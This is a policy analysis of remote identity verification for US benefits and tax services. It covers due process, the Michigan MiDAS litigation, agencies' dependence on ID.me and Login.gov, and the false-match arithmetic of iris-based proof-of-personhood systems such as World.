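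A state could close most of the gap by accepting the claim first and checking identity afterwards, as nine of the 31 agencies did. The claimant would then have a filing date and a right to a written decision, and the state could hold the first payment until she passed the check. The state would have to process more fraudulent applications, which is a real burden when criminals file automatically. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025) similarly allows providers to handle difficult cases by giving the applicant limited or temporary access.

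### What the Constitution requires once there is a decision

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments before giving her a hearing. She was entitled to timely notice with reasons, a chance to answer the evidence in person and an impartial decision-maker. The majority reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she fights the decision.

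The court asked for less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned Social Security disability benefits. It let the government stop payments first and hold the hearing later, since disability benefits did not depend on financial need and the decision rested mostly on medical reports. It set out three factors for judging how much procedure a case needs:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose;
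- the risk that the procedure will take it from her wrongly, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and work of providing those safeguards.

The Supreme Court has not applied this test to an automated identity check, but the evidence suggests how it would apply. A laid-off worker's benefits may be her only income. Remote checks reject many genuine people, and California's referees now approve most of the claimants they see, so a second look by a person would probably correct many errors. The government's interest in stopping fraud is strong, and was stronger in 2020. A state would find it hard to defend a final rejection by software that no human reviewed, but could more easily defend a short hold on a first payment while staff examined the documents. Cutting off someone already receiving benefits would need more justification,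 because she may depend on them.

The Social Security Act's "when due" rule limits delays in paying benefits, independently of the Constitution. In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the Supreme Court used the rule to stop California from automatically suspending benefits whenever an employer appealed an award. The Labor Department also reads the rule as requiring states not to pay benefits that aren't due, including benefits claimed by impostors.

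### The Labor Department's rules for identity checks

Under the department's 2021 guidance, a state that doubts a claimant's identity must first send her a notice that explains the problem, lists the documents the state will accept, tells her where to send them, sets a reasonable deadline and warns her what will happen if she doesn't reply. The state must also accept a wide enough variety of documents for all claimants to have equal access, and offer another method to people with a disability or limited English.

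If an applicant doesn't satisfy the state about her identity, the state must send her a written decision that gives the facts, what it asked for, what it received and why that was not enough. The decision must also explain how to appeal. When the doubt comes from a match with a federal database, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 adds safeguards.

The rules are stricter once payments have begun, because the state has already found the claimant eligible. The state needs evidence on record before it pauses payments, and a bank returning money without explanation is not enough. Once the state detects a problem, for example through a software flag, it must decide by the end of the following week. If it misses that deadline, it must keep paying while it investigates.

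California's mass suspension came a few months before this guidance, but the department had already set out the timing rule in earlier letters. Genuine claimants typically lost several weeks of payments, so EDD appears to have missed the deadline for a very large number.

The department also distinguishes failing to reply from fraud. A state can stop future payments when a claimant doesn't reply, but her silence alone doesn't establish that she must repay benefits she has already received. EDD ignored this distinction when it counted people who didn't respond as fraudsters. The department also forbids states from letting an automated system make a fraud finding.

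A denial for not replying lasts only until the claimant provides what the state asked for. Sending the documents may therefore restore payments faster than an appeal, although a claimant would be wise to appeal as well if the appeal deadline is close. The department recommends that the decision explain how to comply, to avoid unnecessary hearings.

Some rejected claimants find that an identity thief has already claimed in their name. The department tells states to give these victims a second identity check when they claim, with as little burden as possible, and not to pursue them for the thief's overpayments. It also suggests moving the thief's claim to a separate record, so that the fraud no longer appears under the victim's Social Security number.

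How well states follow the guidance is less certain. Before a state joins the department's Login.gov service, federal staff spend about two weeks reviewing its answers to five questions about due process. If they find problems, the state can join anyway and normally has 12 months to fix them. A claimant rejected in the meantime may get a notice that the department already knows is inadequate.

### The Michigan lawsuits

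In Michigan, getting a remedy took a long time even though the state had issued decisions and kept records. The state used its MiDAS system to accuse people of fraud, wrongly, and then took money from their wages and tax refunds. The claimants sued in federal and state courts.

In the federal case, Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued agency officials and companies that had helped build the system. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected that defence to the due process claim. The claimants had alleged that the state took their money without adequate notice or a hearing, and the judges held that the law had clearly forbidden this long before 2013. The ruling let the claim proceed but awarded no damages.

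Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency itself in state court in 2015. The case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. In 2019 the court allowed the suit, but only for people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, because Michigan gives people six months to bring such a claim and Bauserman had filed on 9 September. In July 2022 the court ruled that claimants could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle.

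Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023) reported that about 40,000 people had received computer-made accusations, but the lawyers' list of eligible people had only about 8,100 names. The cut-off date was unrelated to how badly the state had treated anyone. It excluded a man whose wages the state first seized in February 2015 but not one whose wages it first seized that April.

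People on the list had to return two forms to be paid, although the state already had an estimate of what each of them had lost. A notice went out on 1 February 2023. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) gives the deadlines as 5 April for the registration form and 14 April for the claim form. About 3,200 people took part, which was about 40 per cent of the list and 8 per cent of those accused.

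A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. It came to about $6,250 per participant before legal fees. The claimants' lawyer, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan (2024) that every participant would recover more than 100 per cent of their losses, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would get substantially more. The state had separately refunded $20.8 million, so some people outside the settlement also got money back.

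A claimant who gave up at an identity check would have a weaker case than Bauserman's. The settlement in that case covered people with a fraud finding on file and a date on which the state took their money. She would have neither, and would also have to show that she had qualified for benefits.

### The company's terms and its duty to correct mistakes

The terms that claimants accept when they sign up make it harder to sue the credential provider. An older copy of ID.me's *Terms of Service* requires binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. It also includes a class action waiver, which prevents users from suing together as the Michigan claimants did. Consumer Rights Wiki's *ID.me terms required for IRS sign-in* (2026) reports that the current terms still require arbitration outside small claims court, unless the user opts out within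 30 days of accepting them. Few people who have just lost a job will read the terms closely enough to do that. The terms govern only disputes between the user and the company, so claimants can still appeal the state's decision.

ID.me's agreement with its government customers bars them from using its verification products for purposes that fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law gives people the right to see and dispute the information in consumer reports, and to be told when someone has used a report against them. The clause doesn't settle whether the law applies in a particular case, but it shows that ID.me does not intend its checks to give people those rights.

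NIST's 2017 guidelines required providers to have a complaints process that applicants could easily find and use. The 2025 edition strengthens the rules on redress and recommends that organisations track how quickly they respond. It also requires every provider to have a process for people who can't meet the normal requirements. A draft would have made trusted referees compulsory, but the final version only recommends them. It also recommends allowing an applicant reference, someone who can vouch for the applicant, such as a shelter worker who knows a homeless man without documents.

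These duties help only with proving identity. A provider that corrects its mistake can issue the login, but only the agency can pay the weeks of benefits the claimant missed.

### Whether detailed notices help fraudsters

Agencies sometimes resist explaining a rejection because the letter may go to a thief. The concern is fair, since the state has to use the contact details on the claim, which an impostor may have supplied. A thief who learns that a claim was rejected because its address appeared on too many others will use a different address next time. An ordinary benefit letter also names the victim's employer, which could help the thief answer security questions elsewhere.

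The Labor Department's rules deal with much of this by separating what a genuine claimant needs from what a thief could use. When a state suspects identity theft on a new claim, the department recommends leaving the employer's name and number out of the first letter, then sending the full letter once the claimant has proved her identity. It still requires the state to explain the problem and list the acceptable documents. A thief gains very little from reading "We could not match your surname to your Social Security number, so please send a marriage certificate or a new Social Security card," because he would still have to produce the document. The state doesn't have to reveal the score that triggered the letter or the threshold it used.

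Vague letters also do less to stop thieves than their defenders assume. A gang that files hundreds of claims can work out the rules by comparing which ones succeed, but a genuine claimant has only one claim to learn from. If she is told only that the state was "unable to verify" her identity, she may send another copy of the same licence and fail again.

Some signals, such as a shared address or computer, are harder to explain safely. A state can ask a claimant to prove she lives at an address without telling her how many other claims use it. But if she appeals, the state will need to disclose enough evidence for her to respond. The department encourages states to identify shelters, libraries and similar shared places in advance and stop counting them as signs of fraud, so that people aren't sent the letter for using them.

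## Dependence on the companies that verify identity

States often can't tell a claimant why she failed an identity check because only the company that ran the check has a record of the reason. Critics say that agencies suffer from lock-in, meaning they stay with a supplier they would otherwise drop because leaving would cost too much. Of the two agencies with the longest public record, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced in 2022 that it would move away from ID.me but still uses it, while California has replaced ID.me with another company for most claimants.

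### What makes a provider hard to leave

Reusable accounts probably create the strongest dependence on a provider. Someone who has verified their identity with ID.me for the IRS can use the same login at the Social Security Administration. Each agency that joins gives people another reason to hold an account, which makes the provider more useful to other agencies because more of their users are already verified.

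Both main providers have grown quickly. The ID.me figures below are the company's own, some of them taken from GovCon Wire. The earlier Login.gov figure comes from GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) and the later one from two senators.

| Provider | When | Accounts | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me | Early 2026 | 156 million | 21 federal agencies |
| ID.me | July 2026 | 172 million | 22 federal agencies |
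| Login.gov | June 2025 | Over 100 million | More than 40 federal and state agencies |
| Login.gov | October 2026 | Over 180 million | 54 agencies and states |

These totals count accounts, not people whose identity has been verified. ID.me's members include shoppers who joined for military or nurses' discounts, and many people use Login.gov only to sign in. Neither total shows how many people could use a new agency's website without proving their identity again.

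California's figures give some idea of how much a state relies on claimants' existing accounts. In the first nine months of 2024, 647,928 unemployment claimants were pre-verified with ID.me, while only 71 per cent of newcomers passed. If the state had switched to a provider that none of the pre-verified claimants had used, and they had passed at the newcomers' rate, about 188,000 of them would have failed or given up. The true number would be lower, because these people had already passed such a check once and the newcomers included impostors. But officials considering a change of provider would still have to plan for some claimants failing or giving up.

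Paying for each verification makes it more expensive for an agency to change providers, because the new provider will charge to verify the same people again. The IRS pays for ID.me only when someone passes, and V3Gate, the reseller that supplies the service, told GAO that this rewards good performance. The rule is sensible in that the company earns nothing by turning people away, but it also gives the company little reason to spend staff time on difficult cases, unless the fee is higher for a long video call than for two minutes of self-service.

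No published price list shows what it would cost the IRS to verify its users again with a new provider, but a rough estimate is possible. According to GAO, the IRS committed $234.7 million to ID.me licences and support between June 2021 and April 2025. Thomson Reuters, which publishes tax news and sells fraud software, reported that 46 million people had obtained ID.me credentials since the IRS rollout. That comes to about $5 each, though the periods may not match and the money also paid for support. Newsroom America's *IRS Marks 10 Years of Individual Online Account* (2026) puts the number of taxpayers with an online account at nearly 38 million, a third more than a year earlier. Verifying all of them again at $5 each would cost about $190 million. The IRS could avoid most of that by sending only new users to a new provider, but it would then have to run two systems for years.

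Switching to another identity verification company takes engineering work. GAO listed 33 IRS applications that required a login in January 2025, and 29 of them accepted only ID.me. The IRS had retired its own identity check in June 2023, so it had no in-house alternative.

The provider also holds most of the data. The California Employment Development Department (EDD) found that ID.me stored claimants' identity data outside the state's systems and that the state had no access to it. One argument for this arrangement is that it protects privacy, because an agency can't misuse face scans it doesn't hold. The IRS goes further and requires ID.me to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours, and IRS staff inspected the deletion code at the company's premises in Virginia. ID.me officials complained to GAO that the IRS's privacy rules had weakened the company's defences against fraud.

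Quick deletion also destroys evidence. If the software wrongly rejected a woman's selfie in March and the company then deleted it, nobody can rerun the comparison in June. The agency could answer many of the same questions from a log of which step failed and why, without anyone keeping her facial data, as long as it has a right to see the log.

### California's attempt to assess its tools

In June 2021, EDD asked ID.me and Thomson Reuters for documents and data, the first step in a plan to compare its fraud tools' results with its own final decisions. It hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to make the comparison and to score each tool's features against a reference list.

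ID.me did not supply enough information, so EDD fell back on checking whether the company met Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2). EDD had chosen ID.me in 2020 because it met IAL2, so the check could only confirm EDD's original reason for choosing it.

The assessment of Thomson Reuters got further, although it is not much more informative. The tool had all eight features on the reference list, including a scorecard for each claimant and a street-level view of their address, but having these features doesn't show that its scores were accurate. EDD tested the tool's output on two samples of claimants but published no error rates. It reported that the tool had met its needs during the pandemic, and that it had recalibrated the rules in January 2022 to affect fewer legitimate customers.

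The California Employment Development Department (EDD) conceded that some of what it needed was proprietary and said it would ask for new contract terms to get "full access". Two years later, it was still working out the "constraints and limitations" on its access to the algorithms and rules in Thomson Reuters' tool. EDD recorded that ID.me had sent its annual review of conformity with the NIST standard.

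EDD was in a weak position to insist. It had adopted both tools within three months of each other in late 2020, during an emergency, and a customer has far more leverage before signing a contract than after. The state was also responsible for some of the secrecy, since California law lets EDD withhold details of its fraud tools.

The IRS, by contrast, had a dashboard from ID.me showing how many people tried to verify their identity, how many passed, the route they took and the step at which others failed. GAO found that the IRS couldn't show it had set measurable goals for the programme or used the data to evaluate ID.me, and that it was relying on the company's assessments of itself. IRS officials said this type of contract did not require a performance plan.

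The dashboard's "true pass rate" shows why it matters who chooses the measure. According to GAO, it left out people who gave up and people ID.me considered very likely to be fraudsters. If 1,000 people start, 600 pass, 100 fail, 200 give up and ID.me considers 100 very likely to be fraudsters, the true pass rate is 600 out of 700, or 86 per cent, although only 60 per cent of those who started passed. GAO suggested that if the IRS set its own goals, it might decide it needed to count the people who gave up. The IRS agreed to all four of GAO's recommendations.

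An agency needs a contract that gives it full access to the data, but that access does little good unless someone at the agency wants to know what the data shows.

### Why the tax agency still uses ID.me

In February 2022, during the controversy over face recognition, Senator Ron Wyden announced that the Treasury was moving away from ID.me (Senate Finance Committee's *IRS Plans to Transition Away from ID.me Facial Recognition*). He acknowledged that the transition might take time, and ID.me still verifies taxpayers nearly five years later.

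Lock-in is a poor explanation for the first part of that period, because Login.gov could not yet do what the IRS needed. In spring 2022 the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, told senators that Login.gov could not handle the traffic, since about a million people a week had been trying to create accounts (NSTP's *E-Services Sign-In to Migrate to ID.me*). He also testified that about 70 per cent of people got through ID.me, compared with about 40 per cent under the IRS's old system. When the IRS set up Direct File, its free tax-filing pilot, it called ID.me the only qualified option, according to Biometric Update's *US tax office chooses ID.me over Login.gov for digital ID pilot*. Until October 2024, Login.gov did not meet IAL2, the level the IRS had decided its sensitive applications needed, although GSA had told customers that it did.

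The IRS could have switched to Login.gov from October 2024, and its officials told GAO that they were planning to use it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Expand IRS Online Account Functionality* reports that the IRS paused this work in December 2025. That month, the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2025) removed Login.gov from the list of approved providers for registering with its e-Services for tax professionals. Within weeks, the Treasury signed its $1 billion agreement with ID.me (Biometric Update's *US Treasury awards ID.me $1B five-year contract*). The IRS may have paused the work because of the cost of moving or because of doubts about Login.gov's security, which it had expressed before.

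It is unclear whether the Treasury let other companies compete to provide the service. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, calls the agreement a sole-source contract, meaning that the agency did not invite other companies to compete. BidPulsar's *ID.me Sole Source Justification*, a summary of the official notice, supports that. But HigherGov, which republishes federal procurement records, lists the first order under the agreement as fully and openly competed. The discrepancy may come from how officials coded the order, and the notice is the better evidence. The order was for up to $77.1 million over one year, while the IRS had previously committed an average of about $60 million a year. The billion dollars is a ceiling, and the Treasury need not spend it all.

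On 31 August 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to use Login.gov, and by late October the IRS was accepting both providers. The IRS added Login.gov within two months, so the technical obstacles can't have been very large, although it had presumably done much of the work before the pause.

In the same week in October, the Treasury began requiring ID.me for TreasuryDirect, the only electronic platform for buying and redeeming US savings bonds. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote on 29 October to ask for a delay until after the 2027 tax deadline (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*). They argued that older people hold most of the bonds and may struggle with the change, that Login.gov now offered the same assurance level, and that the "technical basis for continuing to require ID.me is unclear." The Treasury replied that ID.me was a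 trusted tool that would protect users from identity theft, which supports checking identity but not relying on one company to do it.

The senators' point about older bondholders is weaker, because Login.gov would also ask them to photograph a driving licence. On its sign-in page, the IRS still directs three groups to ID.me: people who live abroad, people who have a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number, and people without a smartphone or tablet that has a camera. The IRS depends on ID.me to serve these groups because Login.gov has not built a route for them. If the IRS dropped ID.me now, many of them would lose online access.

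### How California changed vendor

California's experience is the best evidence that agencies can change identity verification companies. In 2023 EDD held a competition among four of them and chose Socure. ID.me's contract was due to expire in June 2025, and a year later, after a pilot, all online claimants were starting verification with Socure.

This was easier because claimants sign in to myEDD, the state's own portal, before they go through an identity check. The state therefore owns the account and can change verification companies without making claimants open a new login. At the IRS, the ID.me account is the login, so replacing the company means replacing the accounts of millions of people. An agency that wants to be able to switch companies later should probably use California's design, even though its users lose some of the convenience of one account for everything.

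Even with that advantage, the change took nearly three years from the competition to the full launch, and it was only partial. EDD had described Socure as a replacement for ID.me and said it could also handle documents, selfies and live video interviews, but it kept ID.me for claimants whom Socure can't confirm from data alone. EDD has not explained why. It may have wanted a separate company as a backup, or it may have found ID.me's referees and existing accounts too useful to give up.

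### The order to use Login.gov

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, set out the federal government's response to this dependence in memorandum M-26-18, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026). The memorandum separates identity verification from authentication (signing in to an existing account), two services that agencies often buy together.

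Agencies must offer Login.gov as a sign-in option on every website where members of the public use an account on their own behalf, but they may keep other options. The rule is stricter for identity verification, where agencies must use Login.gov's service unless they determine that it doesn't meet the needs of a particular service, its users or its risks. Agencies that keep another provider must present Login.gov as the default for new accounts, and they must phase out any provider that is no longer justified.

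| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | Agencies list all their public websites that have a sign-in |
| Late February 2027 | GSA holds an industry day on commercial identity technology |
| Late April 2027 | Agencies assess the risks of each service and choose its assurance level |
| 31 August 2027 | Login.gov is available on the websites of the most heavily used services |
| End of February 2028 | Agencies report user numbers and performance for every provider on those websites |
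| 31 August 2028 | Login.gov is available on all remaining covered websites |

An agency that can't meet the deadlines must send the budget office a notice personally certified by the agency's head, and share it with Congress. The Department of War and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the sign-on requirement. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so state unemployment offices can keep using any company they choose.

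Vought also required agencies to monitor how their identity checks perform, using figures from the provider, and named pass rates, abandonment rates and completion times as particularly helpful. Agencies must avoid friction that the risk doesn't justify. This appears to be the first time the budget office's rules have told agencies to watch for genuine users giving up as well as for fraud. The 2019 memorandum that the new rules partly replace was mainly about assurance. But agencies don't have to publish the figures, and they have to report them to the budget office only for the most heavily used services.

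The order may not push the private providers out. A December 2015 law requires most agencies to offer the government's own sign-on, but the IRS and others largely went without it for a decade. The order's exceptions are also broad. An agency may keep another provider to avoid burdening "users that rely on an existing sign-on option". This is easier to justify when a provider has already signed up more people, so the exception favours the providers that are hardest to leave. The IRS, with its 38 million account holders, could rely on it for years.

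### Whether Login.gov ends the dependence

The government runs Login.gov but buys much of its identity checking from private companies such as LexisNexis. GSA has chosen eight of 17 bidders to supply identity proofing for Login.gov, under agreements worth up to $194.5 million (Biometric Update). GSA can place orders until March 2034 but has not committed to buying anything.

This is still dependence, but it is milder. If GSA replaces one supplier with another, users keep the same account and may not notice. With eight approved companies, GSA can also threaten to take its business elsewhere, which the IRS could not do in 2021, when Treasury officials found only one vendor certified at IAL2. How much GSA benefits depends on whether it actually moves orders between suppliers, since a long list of approved companies doesn't help if one of them does nearly all the work.

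If all agencies use Login.gov, and Login.gov relies on a database that doesn't yet have a woman's new surname, she will fail verification at every agency. She might still pass at some of them if they used different providers. Vought noted that agencies often pay vendors to confirm details the government already holds. Using those official records directly would reduce reliance on data companies, but it would not help people whose official records are wrong.

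Agencies also become dependent on GSA, which misled them for years about Login.gov's assurance level. When this became known, some agencies could pause their plans or rely on another supplier. An agency that has closed its other contracts would have fewer options. GSA must now meet with its customer agencies at least every three months to hear what they want.

### Private, public or interchangeable providers

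The main argument for private companies is their performance. ID.me's spokesperson told Bracken that the company "has consistently outperformed alternatives" in customer service, access and fighting fraud. No public test compares ID.me with Login.gov, so the claim is hard to check. But ID.me had a compliant service running years before the government did, and it serves taxpayers whom Login.gov can't serve. It also told GAO that it had added support for residents of Puerto Rico and for people in the Mississippi Delta without adequate broadband. Competition also helps, as California found when four companies bid for its business.

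Private providers answer more to their customers than to the people they check, and they collect the kind of data that criminals most want. In September 2026 an identity theft service called Nexus turned out to be selling more than 150 million American driving licences, including ultraviolet and infrared images that show security features. Reports trace the data to a breach at a major identity verification company. Otto (2026), in *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*, reported that six lawmakers had asked five companies, including ID.me, how they protect such data, but did not identify the breached company. ID.me replied that it meets high federal security standards and never sells users' information. The breach also harms agencies that never dealt with the company, because every remote check that accepts a photograph of a licence is now easier to fool.

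In *Identity Crisis*, Kuttner (2026) argues for a public identity provider. He wanted to look up his father's war record, which became public 62 years after his father left the army, but he first needed an ID.me account, which required his Social Security number, a photo of his licence and a picture of his face. He says that access to public agencies is a basic public function and that people should not have to go through a company to get it.

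If the record in his example is public, nobody should have to prove their identity to read it, and a Login.gov check would have been as pointless as ID.me's. He also goes too far in describing ID.me as a monopoly, since federal agencies use Login.gov, Socure and other providers. The stronger argument for a public provider is accountability. GSA's own inspector general investigated Login.gov, published the findings and testified to Congress about them. Similar facts about ID.me came out only through reporters, a leaked message and a congressional inquiry. Wyden and Warren also argue that nobody should have to give a company sensitive data to reach an essential service when a government alternative exists.

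A single public provider has drawbacks too. An outage or breach would affect every service at once. A shared sign-in could also let officials see which services a person uses, from veterans' clinics to tax appeals, unless both the law and the system's design prevent it.

The remaining option is to have several providers that can stand in for one another. The IRS now has two and advises anyone who fails with one to try the other. How much this helps depends on why people fail. Suppose each provider rejects 15 per cent of genuine applicants. If the failures were unrelated, about 2 per cent would fail both. If the same people failed each time, because of a worn licence or an old phone, the figure would stay at 15 per cent. A second provider is most useful when it checks something different, for example when one relies on records and the other has a person look at documents. Impostors also get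 a second try, so if each provider lets through 1 per cent of them, up to 2 per cent would pass one or the other.

Providers would be interchangeable only if agencies accepted verifications that someone else had done. Vought asked GSA to explore whether Login.gov could accept credentials from commercial providers, which would let an ID.me user switch to Login.gov without verifying again. He also told agencies that already rely on Login.gov to add their own fraud controls where needed instead of rejecting its credentials. At present, even the government's own accounts don't always carry over, and the IRS warns that people with a Login.gov account may have to verify again.

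### Digital driving licences

A digital driving licence, which a state issues to the holder's phone, could make users less dependent on verification companies. The state's motor vehicle agency signs the licence data with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. When a benefits website asks for proof of identity, the phone shows the holder which details the site wants and, if she agrees, sends them with the state's signature. The site then checks the signature and confirms that the licence was issued to that phone.

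A forger can copy the look of a plastic card but can't produce a valid digital signature without the state's secret key. Providers don't need a library of templates or a clear photograph to check the signature, so worn barcodes and glare don't matter. Any agency or company can do the check itself and rely on the state that issued the licence, whichever company scans it, which makes it easier to use interchangeable providers. Holders can also share only some of their details, which leaves fewer complete copies of licences for a service like Nexus to sell.

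Digital licences move some of the old problems to the check made when the holder first puts the licence on her phone. If that check uses a photographed card and a selfie, it will wrongly reject some people and accept some thieves. A son who knows his mother's passcode can still use her phone. Not every state issues digital licences, and the claimants who struggle most with online checks are the least likely to own a suitable phone, and some have no licence at all, so agencies would still need referees, post offices and paper.

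The licence also has to be stored in an app, which may come from Apple, Google or a state contractor. If websites accept licences from only one of those apps, its maker gains the kind of hold that ID.me has over the IRS. States can limit this by issuing licences to any app that meets an open standard. Vought gave GSA 180 days to report on digital credentials that agencies could check in this way. His example was proof of veteran status, which is what ID.me started out verifying for shops.

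## What the cases imply for proof of personhood

A benefits agency has to know exactly who a claimant is, but many websites don't need a name. A forum or dating site mainly needs to know that 500 accounts belong to 500 people, rather than to one person using software. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real and distinct human being, without necessarily identifying them. Distinctness is harder to prove, because one real person can run many accounts.

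Demand for proof of personhood has grown because AI can now pass for a person online. Websites used to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights, but AI can solve them. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can browse a site and hold a conversation, and AI can generate a convincing face for a video call. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that imitating people has also become cheap, so one person can run many convincing accounts at once.

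Bots posed as large numbers of people before this technology existed. In 2017, they sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation. A site that needs a fair count of opinions therefore has to limit accounts per person, even if it has no rules about who or what writes the posts.

### Three designs and how far each has got

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that an issuer, such as a state, gives to each person once. Suppose a woman uses hers to join a forum. Her phone combines a secret stored in the credential with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing anything else. The forum gets the same pseudonym every time, so she can't open a second account there. A dating site gets a different one, and the two sites can't link her accounts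 even if they and the issuer pool their records.

Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography. An issuer that checks people over the internet gives up the protection of an in-person check. The paper allows an issuer to rely on a passport because its holder once had to appear in person to get it. But if the issuer accepts a photograph of the passport and a selfie, it will turn away genuine people much as the benefit checks did, and good fakes will get through.

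This design is mostly still a proposal, although the government of British Columbia already issues something similar. Adler and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, disagreed about whether to build on government documents, social connections or biometrics, and they endorsed no particular system.

World, formerly Worldcoin, has gone furthest in practice. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, was co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and anyone not already enrolled receives a credential called a World ID. World had six million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026, according to Biometric Update, the company counted 18 million people who had scanned their irises and used their credentials 150 million times. The World Foundation raised another $52.5 million in July 2026 (PYMNTS's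 *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026)). The alternatives are much smaller. Proof of Humanity, a system popular with cryptocurrency users, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

The European Union is building digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold state-backed versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licences. A wallet mainly proves who someone is, but a state could also let it confirm that the holder is a person without giving a name. Every member state has to offer one by 24 December 2026. Only three had done so by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). An online tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, listed three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots across 37 jurisdictions in late October. On 2 December, a Latvian official said that practically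 no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). He may have been counting only certified wallets, since the Commission had not finished the certification rules.

### Telling one person from millions

A credential based on documents relies on the state for uniqueness, because a tax or population register should list each person once. World has no such register, so it has to compare each newcomer's irises with those of everyone already enrolled. In this one-to-many matching, a false match makes an honest person look like a duplicate, as it did in ID.me's duplicate search.

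The formula for that search applies here too. If *m* is the false match rate for one comparison and *N* the number of people enrolled, the system wrongly calls an honest newcomer a duplicate with probability:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

If *m* is one in a billion and *N* is 100 million, the result is about 0.095, so the system turns away nearly one honest newcomer in ten. It would have wrongly turned away about five million people while growing to that size. Because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people, the system would more likely than not have confused at least one person with a stranger by the time about 37,000 had tried to enrol.

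Real systems avoid most of this by becoming stricter as they grow. Iris software turns each eye into a string of bits and counts how many bits differ between two strings. Two unrelated eyes differ in about half their bits, and the software declares a match if the share falls below a threshold. The University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives the odds of a false match at several thresholds. The last column below applies the formula to them:

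| Threshold (share of bits that differ) | False match in one comparison | Honest newcomers rejected with 100 million enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 4 million | Almost all |
| 32% | 1 in 26 million | 98% |
| 31% | 1 in 185 million | 42% |
| 30% | 1 in 1.5 billion | 6% |
| 29% | 1 in 13 billion | 0.8% |

Lowering the threshold by four percentage points makes an otherwise useless system workable. The same page warns against multiplying the often-quoted false match rate of one in a million by the size of the database, because that ignores the threshold adjustment. In a technical report, Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist whose algorithms most iris systems are based on, compared 632,500 iris images from a border programme in the Middle East with one another. Across about 200 billion comparisons, the false match rate at reasonable thresholds was below one in 200 billion. Even at exactly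 that rate, a system with 100 million people would reject one honest newcomer in 2,000.

A stricter threshold makes the system miss more people who enrol twice. In tests that NIST published in 2018, the most accurate program missed one in 150 enrolled people when it wrongly matched one in 1,000 strangers against a database of 160,000 people. If the false match rate per comparison stayed the same, a database of 100 million would reject about 46 per cent of newcomers. Reducing that share to one in 1,000 would require cutting the rate per comparison more than 600-fold, and more repeat enrolments would go undetected.

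Using both eyes makes the choice easier. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a chapter from an older edition of World's white paper, compares two rules. If a match on either eye counts as a duplicate, the system rejects so many newcomers that it breaks down at a few million users, but it can keep growing if both eyes have to match. The table below applies the second rule to the chapter's three sets of error rates, with 100 million people enrolled. It assumes that errors in one eye are unrelated to errors in the other.

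| Source of the error rates | False match, one eye | Missed match, one eye | Honest newcomers rejected | Repeat enrolments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | 1 in 9 million | 0.014% | 1 in 830,000 | 0.03% |
| NEC software, from NIST tests | 1 in 100 million | 4.5% | 1 in 100 million | 9% |
| World's early estimate for outdoor use | 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

World reported that its own software performed about as well as the first row. On these numbers, false matches should be a minor problem for honest people. The system is weaker against cheats, who need to spoil the scan of only one eye to enrol again, perhaps with a patterned contact lens. The Orb therefore has to detect tampering as well as compare irises, and none of these figures measures how well it detects tampering.

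Published tests have also used much smaller databases than these. According to Axon Wireless, a vendor of iris scanners, the largest database in a published NIST iris test held 3.9 million irises, in 2012. World's 18 million people have about 36 million irises. Early results suggest that iris recognition is fairer than face recognition. NIST reported in 2026 that race, sex and eye colour were generally poor predictors of whether an iris program would miss a match. However, that result covers missed repeat enrolments, not the false matches that hurt honest newcomers.

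### Counting the people turned away

World's totals, like ID.me's, count successes. Its figures of 18 million enrolments and 150 million uses don't show how many people an Orb turned away, or how many of those had never enrolled before. The system records a new person wrongly flagged as a duplicate the same way it records someone caught trying to enrol twice. Agencies handling unemployment claims also mixed honest people with fraudsters when they counted everyone who failed a check as a thief.

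Pseudonymity makes the mistake harder to correct. California could have checked how often ID.me wrongly rejected people by writing to a sample of those who failed or by looking for them in its wage records. An issuer that follows the advice of Adler and colleagues keeps as little identifying information as it can, so it may have no address to write to. The privacy protection is valuable, but it removes the easiest way to measure these errors.

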